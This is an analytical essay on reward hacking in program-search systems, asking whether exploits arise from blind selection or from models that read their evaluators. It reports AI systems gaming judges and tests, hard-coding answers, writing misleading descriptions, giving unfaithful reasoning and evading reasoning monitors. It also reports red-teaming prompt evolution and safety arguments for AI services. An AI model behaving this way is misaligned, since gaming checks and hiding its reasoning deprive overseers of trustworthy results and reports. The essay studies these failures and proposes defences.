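If a gain survives a switch to a different kind of measure, it is probably a real improvement. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an airline customer-service agent. Its system has a language model propose grading criteria, then weights them to match a small number of known outcomes. The researchers built such a metric from 25 training tasks and used GEPA to tune the agent to it. On 25 held-out tasks, scored by whether the agent had done what the customer needed, the tuned agent succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for an agent that GEPA had tuned on the true outcome and 60 percent for the untuned agent.

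The learned metric's 4-point advantage is well within the noise. The 12-point gain over the untuned agent is statistically significant, and it held when both the measure and the tasks changed. However, the metric had been fitted to the true outcome, so the two measures were closer to each other than a judge's opinion and a real result would often be.

Lumer and colleagues ran a similar but smaller check. They worried that their judges might favour the agent's style because both came from the same company, so they rescored 12 tasks with a judge from another company. The gain on those tasks was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original judges.

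A score that falls under a new evaluator is harder to interpret, because the new evaluator may be the faulty one. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one language model worked less well when a different model applied them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9 percent. A candidate that legitimately earned a high score from a good judge might score much lower with this one.

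### Changing the flaw and counting the proposals

These tests all examine a finished exploit, but the two explanations differ on how the exploit arose. A stronger test would repair the flaw, introduce a different one elsewhere in the evaluator, and count how many proposals the inner model makes before a new exploit appears. If the model reads the evaluator and aims at its flaws, it should need only a few. If the model hits flaws by accident and the search keeps whatever scores well, it should need about as many as before, provided the new flaw is as easy to hit.

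That condition is the difficult part. To check it, the experimenter can ask the same model for several thousand proposals with the evaluator hidden, and measure how often they exploit each planned flaw by accident. Suppose the rate for the new flaw is 0.001. Blind selection then has about a 5 percent chance of producing the exploit within 50 proposals. If three different flaws each had that rate, the chance of blind selection producing all three exploits, each within 50 proposals, would be less than 1 in 8,000.

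Without this baseline, the two counts are a poor guide because waiting times for rare events vary widely. Even if both flaws are equally easy to hit, the second wait has about a 9 percent chance of being less than a tenth as long as the first. The experimenter also has to remove programs with the old exploit from the archive, since the model might adapt them. The test must be run both with the evaluator's code visible and with it hidden.

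CacheCraft offers a natural case, since its repair seems to leave a gap that rules could exploit by keeping tokens in blocks. A model with the evaluator's code in its prompt could see the gap, while blind selection would find it only by chance.

Two experiments come close to this test. In the closer one, Lyu and colleagues trained their small model by reinforcement learning with a judge's verdict as the only reward. To predict which kind of worthless answer the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often the untrained model wrote each kind by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first used the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit in 6 of the 12 runs, and the untrained model's rate alone did so in 2.

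They then blocked one kind of answer with a rule, as a developer might after noticing an exploit, and repeated four of the runs from the start. Beforehand, they had recorded which exploit they expected next and the time window in which it would take hold. They were right about both in three of the four runs.

Blind selection predicts this. The model determines how often an answer is proposed and the judge determines how often it is accepted, so changing the judge does not change the proposal rate. If the model could read the judge, the formula would no longer hold, because the model would more often propose whichever answers that judge accepts. The product of the two rates is therefore a good baseline for a test in which the model can read the judge. This experiment did not include that case.

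The numbers won't carry over to program search. The untrained model wrote worthless answers of these kinds only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues raised the rates by mixing such answers into its earlier training. In the main runs, each exploit had to be rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold, whereas one success is enough in an archive that keeps the best program.

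The other closely related work is SocioHack, the set of simulated regulations. Liu and colleagues used two methods that patch each loophole after the model exploits it. With both methods, the model could read the rules and every patch, so it had the access that Lyu and colleagues' model lacked.

Their main results give the share of known loopholes found, not the number of proposals between exploits, but the order of discovery is informative. On the real regulations, the first successful plan from the unchanged model with patches in its prompt covered 32 percent of the known loopholes. Its first ten covered 43 percent, and the rest of its budget added nothing. Plain sampling, with no patches to read, covered 34 percent with its first successful plan, 52 percent with its first ten, and 54 percent by the end. Reinforcement learning combined with patches covered 44, 61 and 61 percent at the same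 points.

So a model that could read the repaired rules did not move quickly from one known loophole to the next, unless training also changed its weights. This is weak evidence against fast re-exploitation, because one patch may close several loopholes and leave fewer to find. The model also found loopholes that were not on the list, and these don't count towards the shares. Liu and colleagues conclude that patching pushes the search towards subtler exploits instead of ending it.

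A fast new exploit would be easier to interpret than a slow one, because a model may read the evaluator, notice the flaw and leave it alone, as GPT-5 may have done under the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench. Its proposals would then look the same as those of a model that hadn't noticed the flaw. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to look for mentions of the flaw in the reasoning the model wrote before each proposal, including the proposals that didn't exploit it.

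## Whether an exploit can be read and explained

The usual first step in investigating an exploit is to read the winning program and try to see why it scored so well, which is simpler than searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a flaw. An exploit is *intelligible* if a person can read it and say why it works. Intelligibility can also seem like evidence of what caused the exploit. Whatever wrote an exploit that makes sense presumably understood it, which points to the inner model, while an exploit that makes sense to no one presumably came from trial and error, which points to the search.

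How much a sign like this should count depends on how often it occurs under each explanation. Bayes' rule puts it this way:

$$\frac{P(\text{targeted} \mid \text{sign})}{P(\text{blind} \mid \text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{targeted})}{P(\text{blind})} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{targeted})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{blind})}$$

As an invented example, suppose people can make sense of 98 percent of the exploits that a language model writes deliberately and 95 percent of those it writes by accident. A readable exploit would then raise the odds that the model wrote it deliberately by only 3 percent. An unreadable one would cut those odds by 60 percent, but few exploits would be unreadable. The argument works only if deliberate and accidental exploits differ a lot in how readable they are.

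### A false description and a strange prompt

Two systems come close to a matched test. In each, a language model wrote the candidates, another model helped judge them, and the MAP-Elites method archived them in a grid like OpenEvolve's. The exploit was a few plain English words in one system, and in the other it was text so unusual that the scoring model misjudged the results. *AI Finds A Way* describes both, though some details differ from the original papers.

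The first system is ACES, which invents programming puzzles (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023, *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*). In ACES, a puzzle is a short program that checks whether an answer is right. Each cell of the grid stands for a combination of skills that a puzzle might require, such as recursion or hashing. There are 20 skills and 21,700 cells, one for every combination of at most five skills.

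On each turn, ACES picks a cell at random, takes one puzzle from each of the three nearest occupied cells, and shows them to the generator with a request for harder puzzles that need that cell's skills. A solver, also a language model, tries each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards the puzzle if the solver never succeeds, and otherwise scores its difficulty as the percentage of failed attempts. Another model, the labeller, then lists the skills the puzzle needs, which determine its cell.

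In preliminary experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles but still listed the requested skills in the description, and the labeller accepted the list. *AI Finds A Way* says the false claims were in comments at the top of the code. These are probably the same text, since the puzzles that ACES starts from carry their descriptions inside the program. *AI Finds A Way* also reports that the problem arose when the archive began with only three puzzles.

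Sampling from the archive then spread the exploit. ACES chooses cells rather than puzzles, so a puzzle alone in a rare cell appears in prompts more often than one in a crowded cell. If two cells are chosen equally often, and one holds a single mislabelled puzzle while the other holds 50 correctly labelled ones, the mislabelled puzzle will serve as an example about 50 times as often as a typical puzzle in the other. Easy puzzles with impressive descriptions kept appearing in the generator's prompts, and it produced more of them.

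*AI Finds A Way* describes the generator as "lying" about the skills, but the description could also be wrong for a more ordinary reason. The prompt asked for a puzzle with certain skills, and the generator could have described the puzzle it set out to write and then written a simpler one. Neither account of the incident says that the generator knew a labeller would read the description.

Pourcel and colleagues also describe an exploit that they never saw. A puzzle could use a random-number generator to accept any answer one time in 50. The solver would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, and the puzzle would then usually score 96 or 98 for difficulty. The prompt asked for scores between 90 and 100, so this exploit would have helped a model that was optimizing the metric, provided the model had information about how ACES measured difficulty. Its absence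 is mild evidence that the puzzle-writing model wasn't reasoning about the evaluator.

The fix was to have a separate model describe each puzzle without mentioning the requested skills. The labeller now reads that description along with the puzzle and a solution, although *AI Finds A Way* reports that the labeller sees only the code. A false claim might still get through in a function's name. As a further check, Pourcel and colleagues measured the variety of the puzzles with several models that turn text into lists of numbers, none of which the search had used.

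The other system, Rainbow Teaming, evolves prompts that make a language model misbehave. The version published in *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of 100 cells, each pairing one of ten kinds of harm with one of ten styles of attack, such as role play. On each turn, the inner model receives an earlier prompt and the pair to aim for, but no score, and rewrites the prompt once for the harm and once for the style. The search sends the result to the target model and keeps the new prompt if the reply is more harmful than the reply to the prompt already in that pair's cell.

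Samvelyan and colleagues fix the grid cell before the inner model writes anything, partly because a classifier might sort the prompts wrongly. This also rules out the exploit in ACES, because no labeller decides a prompt's position in the grid.

An early version had a different weakness, which Samvelyan described in *AI Finds A Way*. The search kept the prompt whose reply a scoring model rated more likely to be unsafe. That model wrongly gave high scores to odd text, so the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The team replaced the score with a judge that compares two replies and picks the more harmful one. The judge makes several comparisons and takes a majority vote, swapping the order of the replies to cancel any bias toward the first or second.

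In the published paper, Samvelyan and colleagues tested this choice by running one version of the search that maximized the score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and another that used the comparing judge. The prompts from the first version were more successful according to Llama Guard but less successful according to GPT-4, and the researchers also found them worse on reading them. Llama Guard's score can't exceed 1, so the archive almost stopped changing once the prompts neared that limit. The comparing judge could still prefer one successful prompt to another.

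The new judge also reads only the replies, not the prompts. If the early scoring model read both, hiding the prompts may have helped as much as the switch to comparisons, because odd text in a prompt could no longer reach the judge directly.

Nothing suggests that the inner model was targeting the scoring model. It may only have followed instructions, because several of the published attack styles, including slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects, call for unusual text. The ACES generator may also have followed its prompt, at least roughly, since it listed the skills it was asked for. One exploit is much easier to read than the other because the evaluators had different weaknesses. The ACES labeller relied on descriptions, so a false description was enough, while the Rainbow Teaming scoring model made mistakes on unusual text.

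### Readable exploits without a language model

Lehman and colleagues' collection of stories about digital evolution includes many exploits that anyone can explain, although no language model wrote them. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which let them move fast for a short time.

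In 1997, a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an endless board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game. If a person had written this player, the organizers would probably have called it sabotage, but the network's move encoding happened to make huge coordinates easy to produce, and evolution kept the players that won.

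The digital organisms that stopped copying themselves during Charles Ofria's tests are even harder to describe without mentioning motives. "If it was a test environment, they said, 'Let's play dead,'" Ofria told Discover (2005). The organisms were short lists of instructions, so the speech he gave them is figurative. To finally stop them from evading his filter, he tracked copying speed along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This fix didn't depend on understanding the trick, because it works however an organism behaves in a test.

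*AI Finds A Way* compares the organisms with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, in a 2024 test of its ability to find information. The testers hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked a question that only this sentence answered. The model found the sentence and added that somebody might have put it there as a joke or to test its attention. It gained nothing by recognizing the test, while the organisms benefited from theirs even though they had no way of describing it. An investigator therefore needs separate evidence that a system recognizes a test in words and that it exploits the test.

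When a language model writes the candidates, accidental exploits are even easier to read. These models learned to program from human code, so their mistakes resemble human mistakes. CacheCraft's winning programs left out a slice, probably by accident, and any programmer could follow the one-line omission.

### Gibberish that works

The other half of the argument treats unreadable text as the sign of blind search, which is partly right. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens. The reward measured how well another language model then did a task, and did not favour grammatical prompts. Many of the best prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", a prompt for rewriting sentences to change their sentiment.

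The strange prompts often worked well. On a standard test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the five-token prompts reached 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 82.8 percent for a human-written prompt. They were not exploits, since the model did classify the reviews more accurately. A reward based only on the probability of the right label might favour an exploit, a prompt that pushes the model towards the same label for every input, so Deng and colleagues added a large bonus for classifying examples correctly.

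In a second version, they restricted the network to fluent wording but kept the task and the model that followed the prompts. The prompts' perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, fell from about 254,000 to 82. One of the new prompts was "I love my life (". Performance dropped, and the score for preserving the meaning of the original sentence fell from 72.1 to 52.4. So the same blind training can produce gibberish or readable text, depending on which words the network may use.

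The model inside a program search imposes a similar restriction, because it seldom writes anything but plausible code. Selection can then keep only exploits that look like plausible code. In these systems, readability is therefore poor evidence of whether the search or the model is responsible for an exploit, and an investigator who expects blind selection to produce nonsense will often overlook it as the cause.

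The gibberish prompts that Deng and colleagues trained with one language model kept much of their effect on others, including models of a different type. Prompts from small models often worked as well or better on larger ones, but prompts from large models lost much of their effect on smaller ones. The experiments used GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are very old by current standards, so the result may not hold for the models that people now use in optimizers. Still, it shows that strange text does not have to fit the quirks of a single evaluator.

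Unreadable text can also serve a deliberate aim. Zheng and colleagues set out to cheat automatic judges, and used a random search to find the prefix that worked on the Llama judges. The search chose the prefix by its effect on the judge, so nobody needed to know why it worked. An inner model that can write search programs could do the same.

### What a model writes about its own exploits

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they don't always include what influenced them. Even so, the written reasoning looks like a much better source than the finished code.

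Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They put a cue in the prompt that affected the model's answer, then checked whether the model described the cue's influence. Three reasoning models described this influence much more reliably than all the ordinary models tested, including GPT-4o. Another experiment suggested that training with reward models, which score a model's answers, makes the model's explanations less faithful. Chua and Evans caution that the tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness. The models are also old now.

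The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal their intention in their reasoning when a hack takes many steps and a lot of exploration, but frequently carry out direct hacks without mentioning them. Presumably a model has to write down the intermediate steps of a long plan but can manage a short one without notes. An exploit with many parts that earns nothing until it is complete already suggests that the model, rather than the search process, devised it. Reasoning would be most useful for explaining short exploits, such as returning the input unsorted, but models are most likely to leave these unmentioned.

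*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a task in which this silent kind of hack is possible. A small model receives a faulty program with some visible tests and earns a reward if its repaired version passes them. It can pass with a lookup table of expected answers while its reasoning describes ordinary debugging. The researchers count how many solutions are lookup tables and, among those, how often the reasoning also contains lookup code. Anyone running a program search could use the same two counts. The first doesn't depend on the reasoning, since the table is visible in the code.

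Training can make a model's written reasoning misleading. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking that an evaluator that checks only the result gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning. That reward does not make the reasoning match what the model did. *AI Finds A Way* points out that a neural network can compute things that never appear in its output, so it remains an open question how far anyone can trust the written reasoning.

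Newer models may be harder to follow. In its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well someone can monitor the model through its reasoning, compared with earlier models. In September 2026, OpenAI also reported that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding came mostly from tests where OpenAI had instructed the model to evade them, so it shows that the model can do this but not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

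Reasoning that doesn't mention the flaw is therefore only weak evidence that the exploit was accidental. Suppose a model mentions the flaw in 40 percent of its deliberate exploits and in none of its accidental ones, and an investigator initially considers the two equally likely. If the reasoning doesn't mention the flaw, the probability that the exploit was deliberate falls only from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. If the model mentions the flaw in just 10 percent of deliberate cases, the probability falls to about 47 percent.

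Repeating the test helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, which they probably aren't. If the model wrote the same exploit ten times, with an independent 40 percent chance of mentioning the flaw each time, the chance that it never did would be 0.6 percent. But an exploit simple enough to go unmentioned once will probably go unmentioned most of the time. In CacheCraft's long run, the inner model's reasoning mode was switched off, so there was no reasoning to read.

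If a developer asks a model why its program scored so well, the model's explanation may show that it understands the exploit now. It is weak evidence of what the model understood when it wrote the program, because a capable model can work out the answer by reading the code, as it could for a program that somebody else wrote. An experimenter can check this by asking the same question of a fresh copy of the model that has seen only the finished program. If the copy gives the same explanation, the original model's explanation adds no evidence about its intention.

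A model's later account of an exploit can be wrong in either direction. Wang and colleagues count sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the people who evaluate it, among the common forms of reward hacking. Such a model might confess to a plan it never had if the developer seems to expect one. A model may also fail to recognize an exploit as one, as happened with most of the loopholes in SocioHack. People's later accounts need the same caution. Pourcel and colleagues wrote that the generator listed skills the puzzles didn't need, and the word "lying" came from a later retelling.

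### Ranking the signs

Some signs are still much better than others. The order below, from strongest to weakest, is a judgement, because no study seems to have measured how often each sign occurs in deliberate and in accidental exploits.

1. **The model's reasoning names the flaw before the first scored use of the exploit.** The timing matters because, after a program has scored well, the search can show it to the model, which may then describe a trick that began as an accident. The AlphaEvolve run on the puzzle with three guards comes closest to this standard, although the result was harmless. Even here, the model might have written the same program without recording its diagnosis. An experimenter could replay the prompt several times with that passage of reasoning removed and see whether the exploit becomes rarer.

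2. **The code depends on a detail found only in the evaluator.** The number 20250126 in EvilGenie is a good example. However, Ofria's organisms also responded to a detail of the evaluator, its fixed inputs, and they came to do so by blind selection over many generations. The sign is therefore strong when the detail appears within a few candidates and weaker after a long search that could have built up the response gradually. It is stronger again if the exploit appears only in candidates whose prompts contained the detail.

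3. **The candidate contains text aimed at a judge.** The false descriptions in ACES look like this, but models describe their code whether or not a judge will read it. The text is better evidence if it would be useless to any other reader, such as an instruction to give full marks. Otherwise the experimenter has to remove the judge, tell the model that nobody will grade the description, and count how often the false claims still appear. If they are just as common, the model wasn't writing them for the judge.

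4. **A person can read the exploit and explain it.** This is close to worthless as evidence of targeting when a language model writes the candidates, because its accidents are readable too. It does help with repairs. Pourcel and colleagues could see that the descriptions were misleading the labeller, so they only had to change who wrote them, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the evaluator.

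## What each answer means for systems built from AI services

A developer can usually fix an exploit in a single program search by adding a check. The cause of the exploit matters more to anyone who wants to build very capable systems out of many limited AI components, because the usual argument that such systems are safe is that each component does only one small job. Eric Drexler made that argument at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

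### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler proposed thinking about *AI services* rather than a single superintelligent agent with goals for the whole world, which is what AI safety researchers had mostly imagined. Each service does a particular kind of task, such as translating a text or driving a car to a chosen place, with limited time and resources. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do any task even if no single service could.

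Drexler gives several reasons to expect this to be safer. One is that optimizing for a narrow task removes abilities as well as adding them, because abilities the task doesn't need use up computing power. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, and an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route. This holds when the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalizes resource use and unwanted side effects. Under those conditions, he writes, optimized components will have no spare capacity to think about world domination.

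Another reason is that developers can control what goes into each service even if they don't understand how it works inside, and a service can't pass on information it never had. They can also test services separately, reuse the reliable ones, and have some criticize the proposals of others. Finally, Drexler argues that a group of services need not act like one agent with one goal. Some compete, and those that are fixed functions can't negotiate with each other, so they can't adapt their behaviour to collude.

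Program search is easy to treat as an AI service. Drexler argues that optimizing an AI system for a given task, on given machines and in a short time, is itself a limited task that needs no open-ended action in the world.

He does not claim that services are safe by default. He takes seriously the possibility that agent-like behaviour will emerge from connected services, because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures. He also expects perverse interactions between services to be routine. In one of his examples, a reinforcement-learning system with internet access aims to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a price will fall and then make it fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

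### Tuning the whole system on its results

Suppose a company's support desk uses three AI services, which draft replies, check facts, and decide when to close a case. An optimizer tries different prompts and settings for all three and keeps the combination with the fewest reopened cases. That combination produces long, technically correct replies that customers find so tiring that they give up. None of the services has the goal of discouraging customers. The tendency comes from the loop that tuned them together, which is not part of any single service.

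Richard Ngo, who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, made a related argument in his blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He expects companies to remove people from the process for efficiency. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice, or on another AI's execution of it, has no reason to stay. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes decisions and may receive an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

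Ngo also doubts that anyone can combine many narrow services to do new tasks without an overseer that understands the world broadly. The overseer would probably have to work over very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans, so it would lack the limits that make the other services safe. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, in which case they disagree about how well such a design could compete.

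On that point, Ngo cites the success of end-to-end training, in which a system learns a whole task at once without people specifying its parts. Drexler expects separately trained parts to do better across many tasks. A driving system rarely sees a child chase a ball into the road, for example, but a general model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds. The support-desk problem arises whether Ngo or Drexler is right, because people can tune separate parts together on a single outcome.

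Economic pressure makes such tuning likely. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems confined to computation in support of humans will be less efficient and less valuable than systems that act on their own. In *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), the blogger Bayesian Investor describes picking companies by rules that tend to reward those that maximize the discounted value of future profits, while making little effort to predict how much the companies will spend on research. This approach violates the limits that Drexler wants for AI services, and it is close to blind selection because the investor rewards results without steering how companies get them.

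Ngo thinks superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent would. Gaming a metric is a smaller failure than Ngo or Drexler had in mind, but it already happens, and its three possible causes have different implications for Drexler's argument.

### If selection is responsible

If exploits arise by accident and spread because they score well, the good behaviour of each service doesn't protect the whole system. Drexler is right that two fixed functions can't adapt to each other, but an optimizer that tries many versions of a drafting service and a checking service can select a pair in which the checker happens to miss the drafter's typical mistake. With 50 versions of the drafter and 40 of the checker, there are 2,000 possible pairs. If each pair has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of this mismatch, there is an 86 percent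 chance that at least one such pair exists. Testing the 90 versions one at a time wouldn't find it, and the pair would score well because nothing flags the drafter's mistakes.

Controls on what each service knows don't prevent this either, because the information about the evaluator reaches the system through the scores.

The argument that optimization trims away unwanted behaviour also works less well here. Drexler's condition was that the objective should penalize unwanted effects, and an exploit is by definition something the objective fails to penalize. Penalizing resource use can make matters worse. For example, a penalty on computing time favours a sorting program that returns its input unchanged, because no program runs faster.

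If gaming comes from blind selection, the risk of it grows with the number of candidates the search tries and the noise in its evaluator. Systems built from AI services probably have noisier evaluators than the published program searches, since a company that tunes its support desk on reopened cases gets only a few measurements a week.

Limiting what each component can do, which is Drexler's main source of safety, may not help. A weaker inner model makes more mistakes, and blind selection can game the metric just by keeping the mistakes that raise the score. A mid-sized open model left out the slice in CacheCraft.

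Drexler suggests a remedy that fits this case, which is to train a separate model to predict whether people would approve of an action or outcome. Developers could test this model on its own, but if its predictions become part of the score, the search will find the cases the model gets wrong, as happened with the scoring model in Rainbow Teaming. It is safer to keep the model out of the loop and use it to review the candidates the search selects.

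### If the model is responsible

If exploits instead come mostly from an inner model that understands the evaluator, giving a service a narrow task doesn't narrow its abilities. The inner model in a program search is usually a general language model with a narrow instruction, so it can have abilities far from its task, which Drexler expected to be reliably absent. For example, a model that packs circles into a square can also read a scoring function and notice what the function doesn't check.

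Drexler argued that services with broad knowledge could still be safe if they stayed focused on their tasks. That may well be true of the dangers he was discussing, such as a translation system that acquires resources for its own ends. His argument is less reassuring about gaming, because an inner model that writes an exploit is doing the task the loop gave it, which is to raise the score, and the exploit requires no long-term plan.

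On this explanation, the risk grows with the model's capability and its access to the evaluator. The best evidence comes from Vesper, the program-search system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. Its inner model is a coding agent that can read the whole project, including the evaluation code, and run and debug programs before submitting one. OpenEvolve used the same models in single calls, without access to the project. Both systems worked on packing 26 circles, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run.

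No program can legitimately score above about 2.88 on this task. The circles' total area can't exceed that of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, which gives $\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$. Any higher score must therefore come from an exploit. The table shows averages over two runs, except for the highest scores, which are the best from either run. Vesper's "trial history" is a database of earlier attempts that the agent can search.

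| System | Inner model | Candidates per run | Highest score, no inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper | GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | Over 10 billion |
| Vesper with trial history | GPT-5.2-Codex | 742 | Over 10 billion |
| Vesper | GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 110 | 2.63586 |
| Vesper with trial history | GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 90 | 2.63598 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 2.54142 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 1,487 | 2.48092 |

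With the stronger model, OpenEvolve tried two to three times as many candidates as Vesper and never produced an impossible score. If blind selection were the cause, OpenEvolve should have produced more impossible scores, since more candidates mean more accidents. The comparison therefore suggests that the agent's ability to read the evaluator and experiment with it explains the difference. But Vesper's agents could also edit files, which creates more ways to break the scoring by accident, and the two systems differ in many other respects. An exploit that scored below 2.88 would also not show up in the table.

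In separate runs, a second agent inspected each candidate that passed evaluation. It flagged 7.8 percent of the stronger model's candidates as exploits, and 16.6 percent when the agents could search the trial history. It flagged none of the weaker model's. The inspector was always GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, which was also the weaker model, so it may have shared that model's blind spots. The runs without an inspector offer some support for the finding of no exploits, because the weaker model wrote about 400 candidates in them and none received an impossible score.

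Vesper's developers conclude that more capable models produce more exploits and that the need for detection grows with capability. Two models and two runs per condition are weak evidence for a trend. The exploit rate doubled with the trial history, which suggests that agents learn from earlier attempts, but two runs are too few to confirm that.

Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and weak services are hard to combine into something competitive. In Vesper's uninspected runs, the weaker model showed no sign of exploits and came within 0.00001 of the stronger model's best honest-looking score, 2.63599. A run cost $42 with the weaker model and $391 with the stronger one. So the dilemma hardly applies to circle packing, but it applies much more to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the choice of model made a large difference.

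Drexler's controls on information suit this explanation better than they suit blind selection, since a service that can't see the evaluator has less information to exploit. But they can't remove what a model learned in training. He also relied on keeping products separate from the process that develops them, while warning that "levels can be collapsed". An agent that rewrites its own scaffolding, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, removes that separation.

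### If it takes both

The third possibility is that exploits become common only when a search and a capable model work together. If so, developers who test each part alone would approve both, even though the combined system games its metric.

Suppose a search will generate 1,500 candidates, and its owner wants at most a 5 percent chance that any of them contains an exploit. The model must then propose exploits in fewer than about 1 in 29,000 candidates. The owner would need about 88,000 attempts without an exploit to establish that with 95 percent confidence by testing the model alone. With 300 clean attempts, the owner could conclude only that the rate is below about 1 percent, and at 1 percent a search of 1,500 candidates would almost certainly produce an exploit.

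Even 88,000 clean attempts would not show how the search process affects the model, because a model tested alone is never given an earlier winner that contains an exploit and never has to continue after honest progress has stopped.

So it makes more sense to test the complete system with the model, budget and access it will have in use, and a few full runs take far fewer resources than tens of thousands of separate attempts. But the result applies only to that combination. Drexler rightly counts the reuse of stable, well-tested components as an advantage of services, but a developer who replaces the inner model with a better one has to test the whole system again.

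### Safeguards that work under either explanation

The table sorts the main safeguards by what they do about accidental exploits and about those a model aims for.

| Safeguard | Accidental exploits | Targeted exploits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check outputs against known limits | Stops those it covers | Stops those it covers, but the model may look for gaps | Somebody has to think of the limit |
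| Reject edits to locked code | Stops them there | Stops them there | Rules out useful changes to that code |
| Insert scoring values when the program runs | Protects those values | Protects those values | Rules out honest changes to them |
| Score winners on fresh tests | Exposes luck and exploits tied to particular tests | Exposes memorized answers | Uses up test data |
| Limit feedback | Reduces overfitting, with little effect on flaws | Makes the evaluator harder to learn about | May slow honest progress |
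| Hide the evaluator's code and data | No effect | Reduces them | Removes useful information about the task |
| Bar suspected exploits from becoming parents | Limits spread | Limits spread | Uses part of the search budget |

The first four are worth having whatever the cause, because they act on the finished candidate.

Output checks usually take the least effort to implement. A single line rejecting scores above 2.88 would have caught Vesper's most extreme exploits, and counting tokens was enough to catch the missing slice in CacheCraft. Designing the checks is harder, because a check covers only the limits someone has thought of, and a strict one may reject valid solutions.

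Comparing two files is enough to enforce edit limits. An instruction is no substitute for that check, as CacheCraft's unenforced boundary and the deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. The evidence for enforcement is fairly good, since read-only tests worked well in ImpossibleBench. When a program has to contain part of its own evaluator, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, inserting values at run time serves the same purpose, though Jin and colleagues don't report how many exploits this prevented.

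Fresh tests take the most resources of the four, because each reuse makes them less fresh. They are worth using on at least the final winner, since much of the apparent gain in the study by Lumer and colleagues seems to have been luck. During the search, hidden, fixed data splits can even make up for the resources they use, as they did for the machine-learning agents that Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested. To run a fresh test, a support desk would try the winning combination on new customers for a few weeks before adopting it, and judge it by something other than reopened cases.

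Google's advice to AlphaEvolve customers includes most of these. In *Evaluator implementation patterns*, Google Cloud divides evaluation into three tiers, which check whether a program is safe to run, then whether it is correct, then how well it performs. It recommends giving programs that fail verification large negative scores, such as −10,000, and computing scores by fixed rules, never with a language model. *Reward hacking prevention* also recommends fixing random seeds during the search and validating the winners on held-out data afterwards.

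The last two are best used together. Fixed seeds make comparisons fairer because every candidate is tested under the same random conditions, but the search can also fit its candidates to those seeds. Scoring the winners on new data shows how much of the gain depended on them.

Google also lists some quick checks, without measurements of how well they work:

- Reject programs that use certain Python features, such as the `os` module or `eval`. This would stop many attempts to tamper with files. But the list doesn't include Python's ordinary function for opening a file, so a program could still read an answer file. It also wouldn't catch the missing slice, or GPT-5's object that counts as equal to any string.
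- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs. This catches programs that gamble on random results, but a hard-coded answer is the same every time.
- Be suspicious of programs that finish in microseconds. This suits slow tasks only, since an honest program can sort three numbers in microseconds. A model that knew about the check could add a delay.

Google also recommends expressing even hard constraints as penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to meeting them, because this guides the search better than a pass or fail. But it warns that programs may score higher by ignoring a penalized constraint. If a delivery planner gets 50 points per parcel and loses 20 for each late one, it gains 30 points by accepting a parcel it can only deliver late. Google suggests either a much larger penalty or a statement in the problem description that solutions violating the constraint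 are invalid. The statement can influence only the inner model, so if the evaluator still gives a late delivery 30 points, selection will favour planners that accept such parcels.

### Safeguards that depend on the cause

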